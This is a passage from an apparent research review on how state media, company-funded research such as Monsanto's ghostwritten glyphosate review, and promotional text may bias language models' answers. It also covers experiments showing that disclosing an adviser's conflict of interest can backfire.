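The gap between a model's answers in Chinese and English could have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what the Publicity Department does. Developers may also have treated the two languages differently in post-training. The training experiment helps address the first possibility, since scripted news moved the model further than other Chinese text did. But neither study shows how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media. The gap also doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because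 English-language text about China has its own slants.

### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. Much of the training text about such a country's politics in its national language should come from its own media. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

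Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country's institutions and leaders than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the two languages gave similar results, or the national language was slightly less favourable. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also largely held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, so it doesn't come only from the way English-language media cover these countries. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, which suggests that answers in these languages aren't simply more favourable about every country.

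China isn't one of the 37 countries, so in that respect the result is independent of the earlier studies. But it is a correlation, and press freedom is correlated with many other things. The six countries with the highest rating are all Nordic or Baltic, while the six with the lowest are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Turkey and Vietnam. The two groups differ in wealth, how much people write online and how they talk about those in power. State control of the media could plausibly explain the difference in answers, and the Chinese case makes this more plausible, but data from 37 countries can't rule out every other explanation.

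Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue, reasonably, that influence through training text fits all six best. The evidence is strong that the training text contains state wording and that such text can change a model's answers, but weaker on how much of the slant in any particular chatbot comes from the state.

The tested models are also old. The human ratings used answers that GPT-3.5 gave in November 2023, and the other audits used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models in 2024 and early 2025. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation, Chinese-English and 37-country results on the newest models available when the paper appeared in May 2026. Their project site has interactive pages for comparing models, but its written summary gives only the original percentages, which shouldn't be taken as the size of the effect in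 current models.

### The training text or the developer

A government can also influence a chatbot more directly, through its power over the company that makes it. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answers about China were more favourable for 99% of the questions, in both languages. This slant might come from regulation, the company's own choices or the model's training text, and the comparison can't distinguish between these causes.

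In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate six world leaders on a five-point scale. The models were DeepSeek from China, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok from the United States, and Mistral from France. If a model's home country determined its opinions, DeepSeek should have rated Xi above Western leaders, and Mistral should have rated Emmanuel Macron unusually highly.

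DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi, and Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. DeepSeek gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Grok was very favourable to Volodymyr Zelenskyy while Elon Musk, the head of xAI, was publicly criticising him. These results are easier to explain if models learn from large amounts of overlapping web text, much of it in English, than if they mainly repeat the views of their makers or governments.

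But DeepSeek did rate Xi higher than the other three models did, especially when the questions were in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional characters, so the difference between scripts could reflect the influence of mainland media. It could also arise if the developer trained the model to be most careful with mainland users. The reasoning that DeepSeek produced before its answers supports the second explanation. In one case, it included a reminder about "avoiding commentary on domestic policies" when discussing Xi.

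Both influences therefore probably affect DeepSeek. The training text is the more likely influence on GPT and Claude, because the Chinese government doesn't regulate their makers. But a score from one to five is a cruder measure than an open-ended answer, and the audit didn't examine any training text.

### State media in other languages

The other text on China's very large web dilutes what its state outlets publish, but smaller languages have less text to dilute state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two open training sets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They used a database that lists state outlets around the world and records whether each is editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled by a government.

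State media supplied 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.0% in Serbian in the Latin script. These totals include the outlets of any government that publishes in the language, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure China's share. They also include independent broadcasters. Government-controlled outlets published 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur and 95.5% of those in Serbian. They published none of those in Norwegian Nynorsk, where state media made up 7.7% of the web text.

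For Chinese the share was only 0.2%, which seems inconsistent with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two projects differed mainly in method. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for state wording on any site. If 12.2% of the matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, those pages would also make up 0.2% of its Chinese text. The projects used different training sets and lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it shows how much a count by web address can miss. The shares for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

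In English, state media of all kinds made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of each crawl, but the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These outlets published much more from 2016 onwards, and many independent outlets began to block crawlers from late 2024. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites in general also tend to block crawlers. The 39% and 93% figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

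State media on opposing sides of a conflict can differ greatly in volume. Li and colleagues gathered 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media and 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. The articles divided into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements only from the Russian side. Where both sides covered the same event, the framing could differ by a single verb, as when Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

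Li and colleagues tested the effect of state media through retrieval, without training a model on it. They asked four older models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. In one version, the model received only state media from the country whose language the question used, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, it received articles from all the countries that claimed the territory.

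When the articles came from one country, answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreigners. This may be because the English articles are argued more forcefully or because English text influences the models more, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When articles from all the claimants were present, the answers were more consistent across languages.

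The model's answers weren't more accurate by the researchers' measure, agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is expected, since Wikipedia is also the standard. But the state media result suggests that adding the opposing side's advocacy doesn't reliably correct a slant, even if it makes the model's answers agree with each other.

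In a language such as Uyghur, where state media produce much of the web text, the same outlets may supply both a model's training text and the pages it retrieves to answer a question.

### Whether the argument extends to companies

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a critical mass of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently enough for a model to pick them up easily, and publishes in a language that makes up little of the training text and is used mostly in one country.

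Their one test outside state media concerns vaccine schedules, the official advice on which vaccines people should have and at what age. Countries give different advice, so a model's answer can show whose advice it has learned. The researchers examined 41 schedules across more than 59 countries and concluded that public health institutions can influence models too, and that how exclusively a language is used in one country matters a good deal. This influence is probably welcome, since a parent in Poland needs the Polish schedule. The finding supports the view that models pick up whatever an institution repeats often and consistently, whether or not it is trying to persuade anyone. But most of these schedules come from governments, so we can learn little from them about sellers.

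Waight and colleagues also say that their argument applies to any large institution, including companies and interest groups. None of the six studies tested this for companies, so it remains a hypothesis. The sellers of the "egg timer" test seem to fit the argument only partly. They publish a lot of text and tend to make the same claims, although each shop uses its own wording rather than a shared script. They don't meet the third condition, because they write largely in English, which has more training text than any other language and isn't tied to a single country. They also can't censor the researchers who disagree with them. A company's influence should therefore usually be weaker than a state's, though it could still be considerable on a narrow subject that few independent people write about.

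Influence from companies that sell a blood test would also be harder to detect than influence from state media. Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English works for state media because the Chinese government controls much of what appears in Chinese and little of what appears in English. Test sellers have no such control over any one language, so the same comparison can't reveal their influence. Researchers could still match sellers' wording against open training data, or continue a model's pretraining on sellers' pages and see how its answers change.

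## Audits and case histories of commercial interests

Researchers have good evidence that medical research funded by companies favours their products more often than other research does, and that finished models show consistent preferences about brands, jobs and investments. They have little evidence about how the two are connected. Waight and colleagues changed a model's training text and measured the effect of Chinese state news, but the audits that found these commercial preferences did no such experiment, so none of them isolates training text as the cause.

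### Company money in medical research

A commercial slant is easiest to measure in medicine because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which pools studies comparing company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers they included compared more than 8,000 trials in total.

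| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-funded against other research | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27). The data on harms are too sparse to support a conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for overall conclusions.

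These effects are moderate. If half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, about 64% of the company-funded ones would be. If companies paid for half of all the studies, a model that reproduced the overall share of favourable studies would give a favourable answer 57% of the time instead of 50%. The effect in the last row of the table could add to this, because people who write about a study often repeat its conclusions without checking them against its results.

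Company-funded trials did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and they reported adequate blinding more often. Filtering for well-conducted research would therefore not remove the slant. Lundh and colleagues conclude that manufacturer sponsorship leads to more favourable findings, though such a comparison can't fully establish cause. Companies may mainly fund trials of products they already have reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference would reflect how well the products work.

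The review's literature search ended in 2015, but the pattern also appears in more recent, prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

The gap may be wider in review articles, which many people read instead of the original studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. With so few reviews, the true ratio between these two rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

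### The ghostwritten review of glyphosate

Readers can discount a trial that names its funder, but ghostwriting hides the interest, as it did in a well-documented case about glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review under the names of three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that, under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". The acknowledgements thanked scientists at Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup, but no Monsanto employee appeared as an author.

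In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of blood cancer, made internal Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee proposed to keep down the cost of a new paper "by us doing the writing", while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee said the company had handled the 2000 review the same way. This was a recollection of events from about 15 years earlier, but in other emails staff praised one another for their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it, according to Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*.

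Alexander Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, wrote that opinion article. In a study published in September 2025, they found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origins. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations.

Government bodies cited the review too. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and called such reviews "the most credible and reliable sources of information". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Health New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. Kaurov says in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that Health New Zealand did so in 2024 guidelines for public health officers, to support a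 statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity.

In December 2024, three English Wikipedia articles cited the review. Some editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others generally reversed these changes. The editors who reversed them argued that the journal had not retracted the paper, that no later scientific review had faulted it, and that the emails might be "cherry-picked".

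e_mln_e and Bayer (2025), in *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?*, defend the editors' caution. (This Bayer is the Wikipedia researcher Tilman Bayer, not the company that now owns Monsanto.) The rule that gives priority to published reviews also keeps unfounded health scares out of Wikipedia. And if an article mentioned the ghostwriting, they ask, why shouldn't it also mention that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that the allegations made no difference to its own conclusions?

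Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025, and it did so that November. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, said it was the first such complaint he had received. In the retraction notice, he objected mainly to Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers. He also wrote that the authors may have received undisclosed payments, and that they had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer, although other studies existed.

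Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had properly described Monsanto's involvement. In a statement printed in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, the company says that most published studies of glyphosate had no Monsanto involvement and that regulators worldwide consider it safe when used as directed. It also quotes EFSA, whose experts knew of the authors' links to Monsanto. The disputed reviews were only two of about 700 references that EFSA had considered on the chemical's toxicity to mammals.

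Bayer's argument about the wider evidence is stronger than its argument about authorship. A reader who sees Monsanto's scientists thanked for "scientific support" wouldn't know that they may have written the text. But ghostwriting doesn't show that the conclusion was false. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while regulators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University, told the Science Media Centre that regulators weigh many studies and that losing one makes little difference.

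In 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis began investigating two more papers that support glyphosate's safety, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*. One is a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, and the other is a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim. The email about the 2000 review had listed these scientists as people whose names could appear on a new paper. Kirkland denies that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and a co-author of the 2015 paper stands by its integrity. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and points out that the 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

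Sixty-six researchers have written an editorial asking *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* to reverse its retraction, arguing that nobody had shown a scientific weakness in the review, but Van den Berg has refused.

The critics also have interests in the dispute. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in challenging the two later papers, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, and the Rockefeller Family Fund supported Kaurov's research. Bayer's stake is very large. According to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy*, it faced roughly 65,000 Roundup lawsuits when it proposed a $7.25 billion settlement in February 2026.

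### From the glyphosate review to a chatbot

For the review to have influenced a chatbot, four things must be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Monsanto staff wrote much of the review | Internal emails, though Bayer says the acknowledgements covered the company's role |
| Other documents passed it on | Citations in papers, government documents and Wikipedia |
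| Models trained on those documents | Likely, because developers commonly use Wikipedia, but Kaurov and Oreskes did not search any training set for them |
| Models' answers became more favourable to glyphosate as a result | Inference only |

Kaurov told AgFunderNews that AI "inherits the biases from Wikipedia and other sites". This is a reasonable guess, but asking a chatbot about glyphosate wouldn't confirm it. An answer that most regulators consider the chemical unlikely to cause cancer would be accurate, and the regulators might have reached that position without the review. Stronger evidence would be a model that reproduced distinctive passages from the review or described it as independent research.

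Still, the case shows that discounting can fail when an interest is hidden. Anyone who trusted the author list would have taken the review for the work of independent experts, including a developer who labelled training documents by their listed authors. In a model that copies frequencies, every later document that repeated the conclusion would also have added to its weight. The retraction may also take a long time to reach models. Shortly after it, AgFunderNews reported that a Google search still returned an unretracted version on a US National Institutes of Health website.

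The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis told the news agency AFP that there are probably many such papers, but that they are very difficult to find without going deep into litigation.

### Models' enthusiasm for AI

Audits start with a model's answers rather than its training text. AI is a useful subject for an audit because many people who write about it sell AI products, courses or investments, and the companies that build the models also profit from enthusiasm about it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus of Bar-Ilan University in Israel tested 11 current models, seven with openly available weights and four sold by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

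In the first experiment, each model received 100 questions such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.23 when it did. It was in nearly every list of startup ideas or subjects to study, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

This shows how prominent AI is in models' advice, but there is no correct share to compare it with. Every question asked for the current top, best or most promising options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. The count of AI recommendations was also generous, since it would have included a list that suggested an "AI-powered" bookkeeping service.

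The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with the wages that employers must report to the US government when they want to hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas. Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 of these records with AI job titles and 1,002 without, matched by year, occupation, state, industry and the government's wage level. They gave the models each job's details, except the employer and the wage level, and asked for the salary. The models overestimated salaries by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

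The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and left every other detail unchanged. An AI title raised a model's salary estimate by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs paid slightly more, which justified some of the increase, but after allowing for this, the models' premium was still about 7% too high.

The swap shows that the title itself caused the higher estimate. But the titles differed in more than the word "AI", and the matching may exaggerate the error. Trabelsi and colleagues matched jobs by wage level but didn't give the models that level. If AI titles usually belong to more senior jobs, higher pay estimates for them would be right in general but too high in a sample where the levels were equal.

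The third experiment used US government figures on degrees and other awards. Given the previous year's number where there was one, the models estimated how many awards a particular university programme made in a given year between 2022 and 2024. The researchers compared 304 yearly records of AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields of computing, matched by type of institution, level of award and the previous year's number. Relative to the real numbers, the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for the others.

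The 28% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 46%. Many of the programmes were tiny, and in 209 of the 608 records nobody received an award, so the researchers added one to every number before calculating ratios. The excess fell to 15% where the previous year's records existed, so part of the effect seems to come from new programmes, which the models may have expected to grow faster than they did.

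### Explanations for the enthusiasm

Promotional text could explain all three results. If companies and universities keep writing that AI jobs pay very well and that AI degrees are booming, a model trained on that text will learn to associate AI with high numbers. But journalists, students and researchers with nothing to sell have also written enthusiastically about AI. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discourse and training data are one possible origin of the bias, but they don't separate interested writers from the rest.

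An earlier version of their paper gives a small reason to suspect that AI's prominence in the training text, as well as praise for it, influences the models. In 12 open models, the researchers measured how close the internal representations of "Artificial Intelligence" and 13 other academic fields were to those of short phrases about academic disciplines. AI was the closest field on average, both to positive phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and to negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline". The measure is crude because some representations are close to almost everything. But if the models had mainly learned praise for AI, one would expect AI to be much closer to the positive phrases than to the negative ones.

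Outdated training data is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form. AI has been growing quickly, so a model using old figures should usually underestimate AI salaries and degrees. A more plausible explanation is that excitement about AI in later text may have raised the models' estimates for 2022 or 2023, since most of these models came out in 2025 or 2026, after most of the years they had to estimate.

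Post-training could also be responsible. Developers train models to present themselves as AI assistants, and people who compare answers may prefer the more ambitious advice. The earlier version of the paper tested 17 models and found a much larger salary bias in commercial models than in open ones, which might have pointed to post-training. In the current version, the title swap had similar effects in both groups. All of these models have been through post-training, so comparing them can't show what it contributed. Measuring its contribution requires a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

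### Where brand recommendations come from

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026), of Cornell Tech, asked 102 models hosted by commercial services about 42 kinds of product. When the models had to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike. When they had to recommend one and then say which they would pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The top answer also changed for 25 other products, for example from Chrome to Firefox and from Google to DuckDuckGo. For cloud providers, it stayed the same.

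The models mostly named market leaders, which presumably have the most text about them, but they mostly recommended smaller brands with a specialist following. This counts against a simple version of the mixture model, in which models recommend the company with the most text about it. A company might therefore flood the web with its name and still not be recommended.

The text still matters, because models had already learned during pretraining to recommend different brands from those they name as well known. Before any post-training, Tulu 3 8B completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. So what people write when they give advice may matter more than how often they mention a brand. Some of those people have a commercial interest, such as reviewers who earn a commission on sales, but Parikh did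 not look at who had written the text.

Parikh then gave three open models a short list containing the brand models usually name, the brand they usually pick and a third brand. The table shows the probability, across the 26 products, that each model chose the brand usually picked over the brand usually named.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
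| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The preference data, pairs of answers with the better one marked, contained almost no advice about these brands. In 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, the better answer recommended the usual pick only three times. Preference training seems to have taught the models a more general taste, which they applied to brands. The same training changed OLMo 3 7B's choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto.

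Parikh suspects that this preference comes from the other models that developers use to judge answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from Tulu's original favourite, preference training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 points. This only partly supports the idea, because Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If a judging model inherited a slant from sellers' text, it could pass that slant on to other models through data that never mentions the product.

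This is the best evidence that post-training can change commercial recommendations. In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, preference training barely moved models' political stances. However, all three models here come from one lab and share much of their training recipe. Also, when Parikh sampled OLMo 3 7B's answers instead of reading its probabilities, the shift came one stage later, in reinforcement learning.

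The recommendations favored a developer's own product in one category, AI assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so models don't reliably favor their developer's products in other categories.

Smaller brands do well in Parikh's study only if the models recognize them. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients. One product in each list had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. If brand names had no effect, the models would have recommended each product about 10% of the time, but none ever recommended an invented brand.

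That is a very strong preference for familiar names, but it isn't evidence that advertising in particular caused it. The training text about a real brand may include praise from dermatologists and customers as well as the brand's own marketing, while an invented brand has no text at all. A cautious shopper might also choose the familiar brand. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) lists how often names appear in training data as only one of several possible sources of models' preferences, along with feedback from users.

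### Corporate responsibility, cryptocurrency and health

Companies write a great deal about their own ethics and environmental record, so models might have absorbed a flattering view of corporate responsibility. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ontrup, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports how several models answered standard questionnaires about the role of ethics in business and the importance of sustainable practices. The answers differed significantly between models, and changed substantially when the researchers asked a model to answer as an employee of a company with a particular culture, such as one that values competition or teamwork.

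The researchers, who work at German universities, say they aim to identify biases in training data, but a questionnaire can't do that. A model whose answers strongly support corporate responsibility could have learned this from companies' sustainability reports, from campaigners who criticise companies or from post-training that rewards agreeable answers. The differences between models suggest that what they learned from the web did not give them all the same view.

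The people who write the most about cryptocurrency often own it. The audit of this subject also comes from an interested party, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington group that promotes Bitcoin. The institute announced its results in *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026). It gave 36 models 9,072 scenarios in which they had to choose a form of money as independent economic agents. According to the institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, the models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of the scenarios, stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency) in 33.2%, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9%.

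These figures may partly reflect the set-up. Software can hold Bitcoin without a bank account, so the choice could be practical. It also doesn't show what the models would advise a person to do with their savings. The news site Parameter reports that Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time and OpenAI's 25.9%. Both companies presumably train on much of the same web text, so a gap that wide suggests post-training or the choice of other data also has a large effect.

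Sellers are also prominent in some areas of health. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots in February 2025. An AI research centre at Wake Forest University School of Medicine funded the test. The researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions and judged half of the answers problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead someone towards an ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

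Clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments, and companies sell supplements to athletes and dieters, so one would expect this ranking if chatbots had inherited sellers' framing. But nutrition science may be less settled than vaccine science, and developers may have worked harder on vaccines because false claims about them attract so much attention. The researchers also wrote their questions to elicit bad answers, and they scored how harmful an answer might be, not whether it favoured someone selling a product.

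## Experiments on people who receive conflicted advice

Readers trusted the glyphosate review partly because they didn't know how much of it Monsanto's employees may have written. The standard remedy is disclosure, which means telling people that their adviser has a conflict of interest. In experiments, disclosure has often failed to protect people and has sometimes left them worse off, because it can change both the advice and how people respond to it. The advisers in these experiments mostly stood to gain a few dollars or a small prize, so the evidence applies better to commercial interests than to political ones.

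### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full procedure and results. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. The estimators estimated the value of the coins in each of six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, whereas the advisers could examine it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Before seeing the jar, each estimator received a written report with one adviser's suggested value. The researchers shuffled the reports every round, so no estimator had a regular adviser.

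Estimators could earn $5.00 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth, less for a larger error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers shared the estimator's interest because they earned more when the estimate was accurate, and the report mentioned this. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. The report did not mention this for half of the conflicted groups, and for the rest it included a note in large bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Advisers also wrote down their private estimate of each jar's value and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

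| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

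Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed. Their average estimate was $6.02 below the average suggestion, compared with $3.35 below it when the conflict was hidden. But disclosure also raised the average suggestion by $4.00, which was more than the extra discount of $2.67, so the average estimate rose by $1.33. The warning might have worked well if the advisers hadn't known about it. If they had still suggested $20.16 on average, the larger discount would have brought the average estimate down to $14.14, almost exactly what estimators said when their adviser had no conflict.

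These results are harder to interpret because most people underestimated the money in the jars, which averaged $18.16, so the inflated advice pushed estimates towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was only two cents too low. Estimators still earned less because their individual estimates missed by more, some too high and others too low. The increases in the size of their errors and in the advisers' suggestions were statistically significant. The rise in the average estimate was not, and the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

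### The house-price experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. They recruited 261 people and asked the estimators to judge what four houses near the campus had sold for. Estimators received a photograph, a map and details such as floor area and the number of bedrooms. Advisers received all this plus the houses' tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each adviser worked with the same estimator on all four houses. In the disclosure condition, advisers had to copy out by hand a sentence saying that their pay depended on how high the estimate was.

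| Average per house | Shared interest, disclosed | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $200,529 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The houses had sold for an average of $190,384, so this time discounting moved estimates towards the truth. Disclosure made estimators discount significantly more, but it also raised the average suggestion by more than $19,000, and the estimators' earnings fell by over a third. The average estimate rose by about $8,400, which was again not statistically significant. So the evidence that disclosure made estimates less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it raised them.

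In the later rounds of both experiments, the researchers announced the true value of the previous jar or house, but estimators did no better afterwards. They had only three such rounds with the jars and two with the houses, which is little time to learn how much an adviser exaggerates.

### Why receivers discount too little

People find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The true population was 281 million, so the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group learned that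 it was random, and a fourth received a vague warning like those brokers print. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

People warned about a conflict also aren't told how large a correction to make. An ideal reader would work this out from the adviser's incentives, but people seem to struggle even when they are told the size of the bias. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online, using photographs of jars and advice based on the averages from the 2005 experiment. Some participants learned that conflicted advisers' estimates were $7.68 higher, on average, than those of advisers paid for accuracy, so they could have removed the bias by subtracting that amount.

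Their average error was $6.95, no better than the $6.49 of people who had only heard that a conflict existed. Robertson measured errors against what well-informed advisers with no conflict privately thought each jar was worth. A few participants reported subtracting about $7, as one would hope. Others decided the adviser was useless and relied on their own guesses, which were much worse. The figure may have helped some people. Of those who received it, 21% did as well as the typical person with an honest adviser, compared with 11% of those who received the plain warning. But that difference was borderline, and the average error suggests that the figure misled others.

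Disclosure can even make a source more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the blogger more as a result. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. Reading a blog is closer than judging a jar of coins to how people encounter commercial text online, where few stop to think about a disclosure at the top of a post.

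### Following advice they distrust

People who are warned about advice may also believe the warning and follow the advice anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in *The Burden of Disclosure* with six experiments on pairs of strangers, most of them recruited from a truck parked in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair, the chooser, picked one of two dice games. Game A had plainly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. The adviser recommended a game in writing, handed over the form, and watched the chooser decide. A conflicted adviser got to roll the dice only if the chooser picked game B.

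When advisers had no conflict, 93% of choosers picked game A, the better game. When advisers had a hidden conflict, 42% picked game B, the worse one, and this rose to 76% when the form included a sentence disclosing the conflict. Disclosure made choosers who were advised to pick B trust the advice less, but it also made them feel more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. The researchers compare this to being approached by a beggar, because choosers begin to feel that the adviser is asking for help, not just warning them, once both people know what the adviser wants.

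| Choosers who picked the worse game | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 42% | 76% |
| In front of the adviser, with larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
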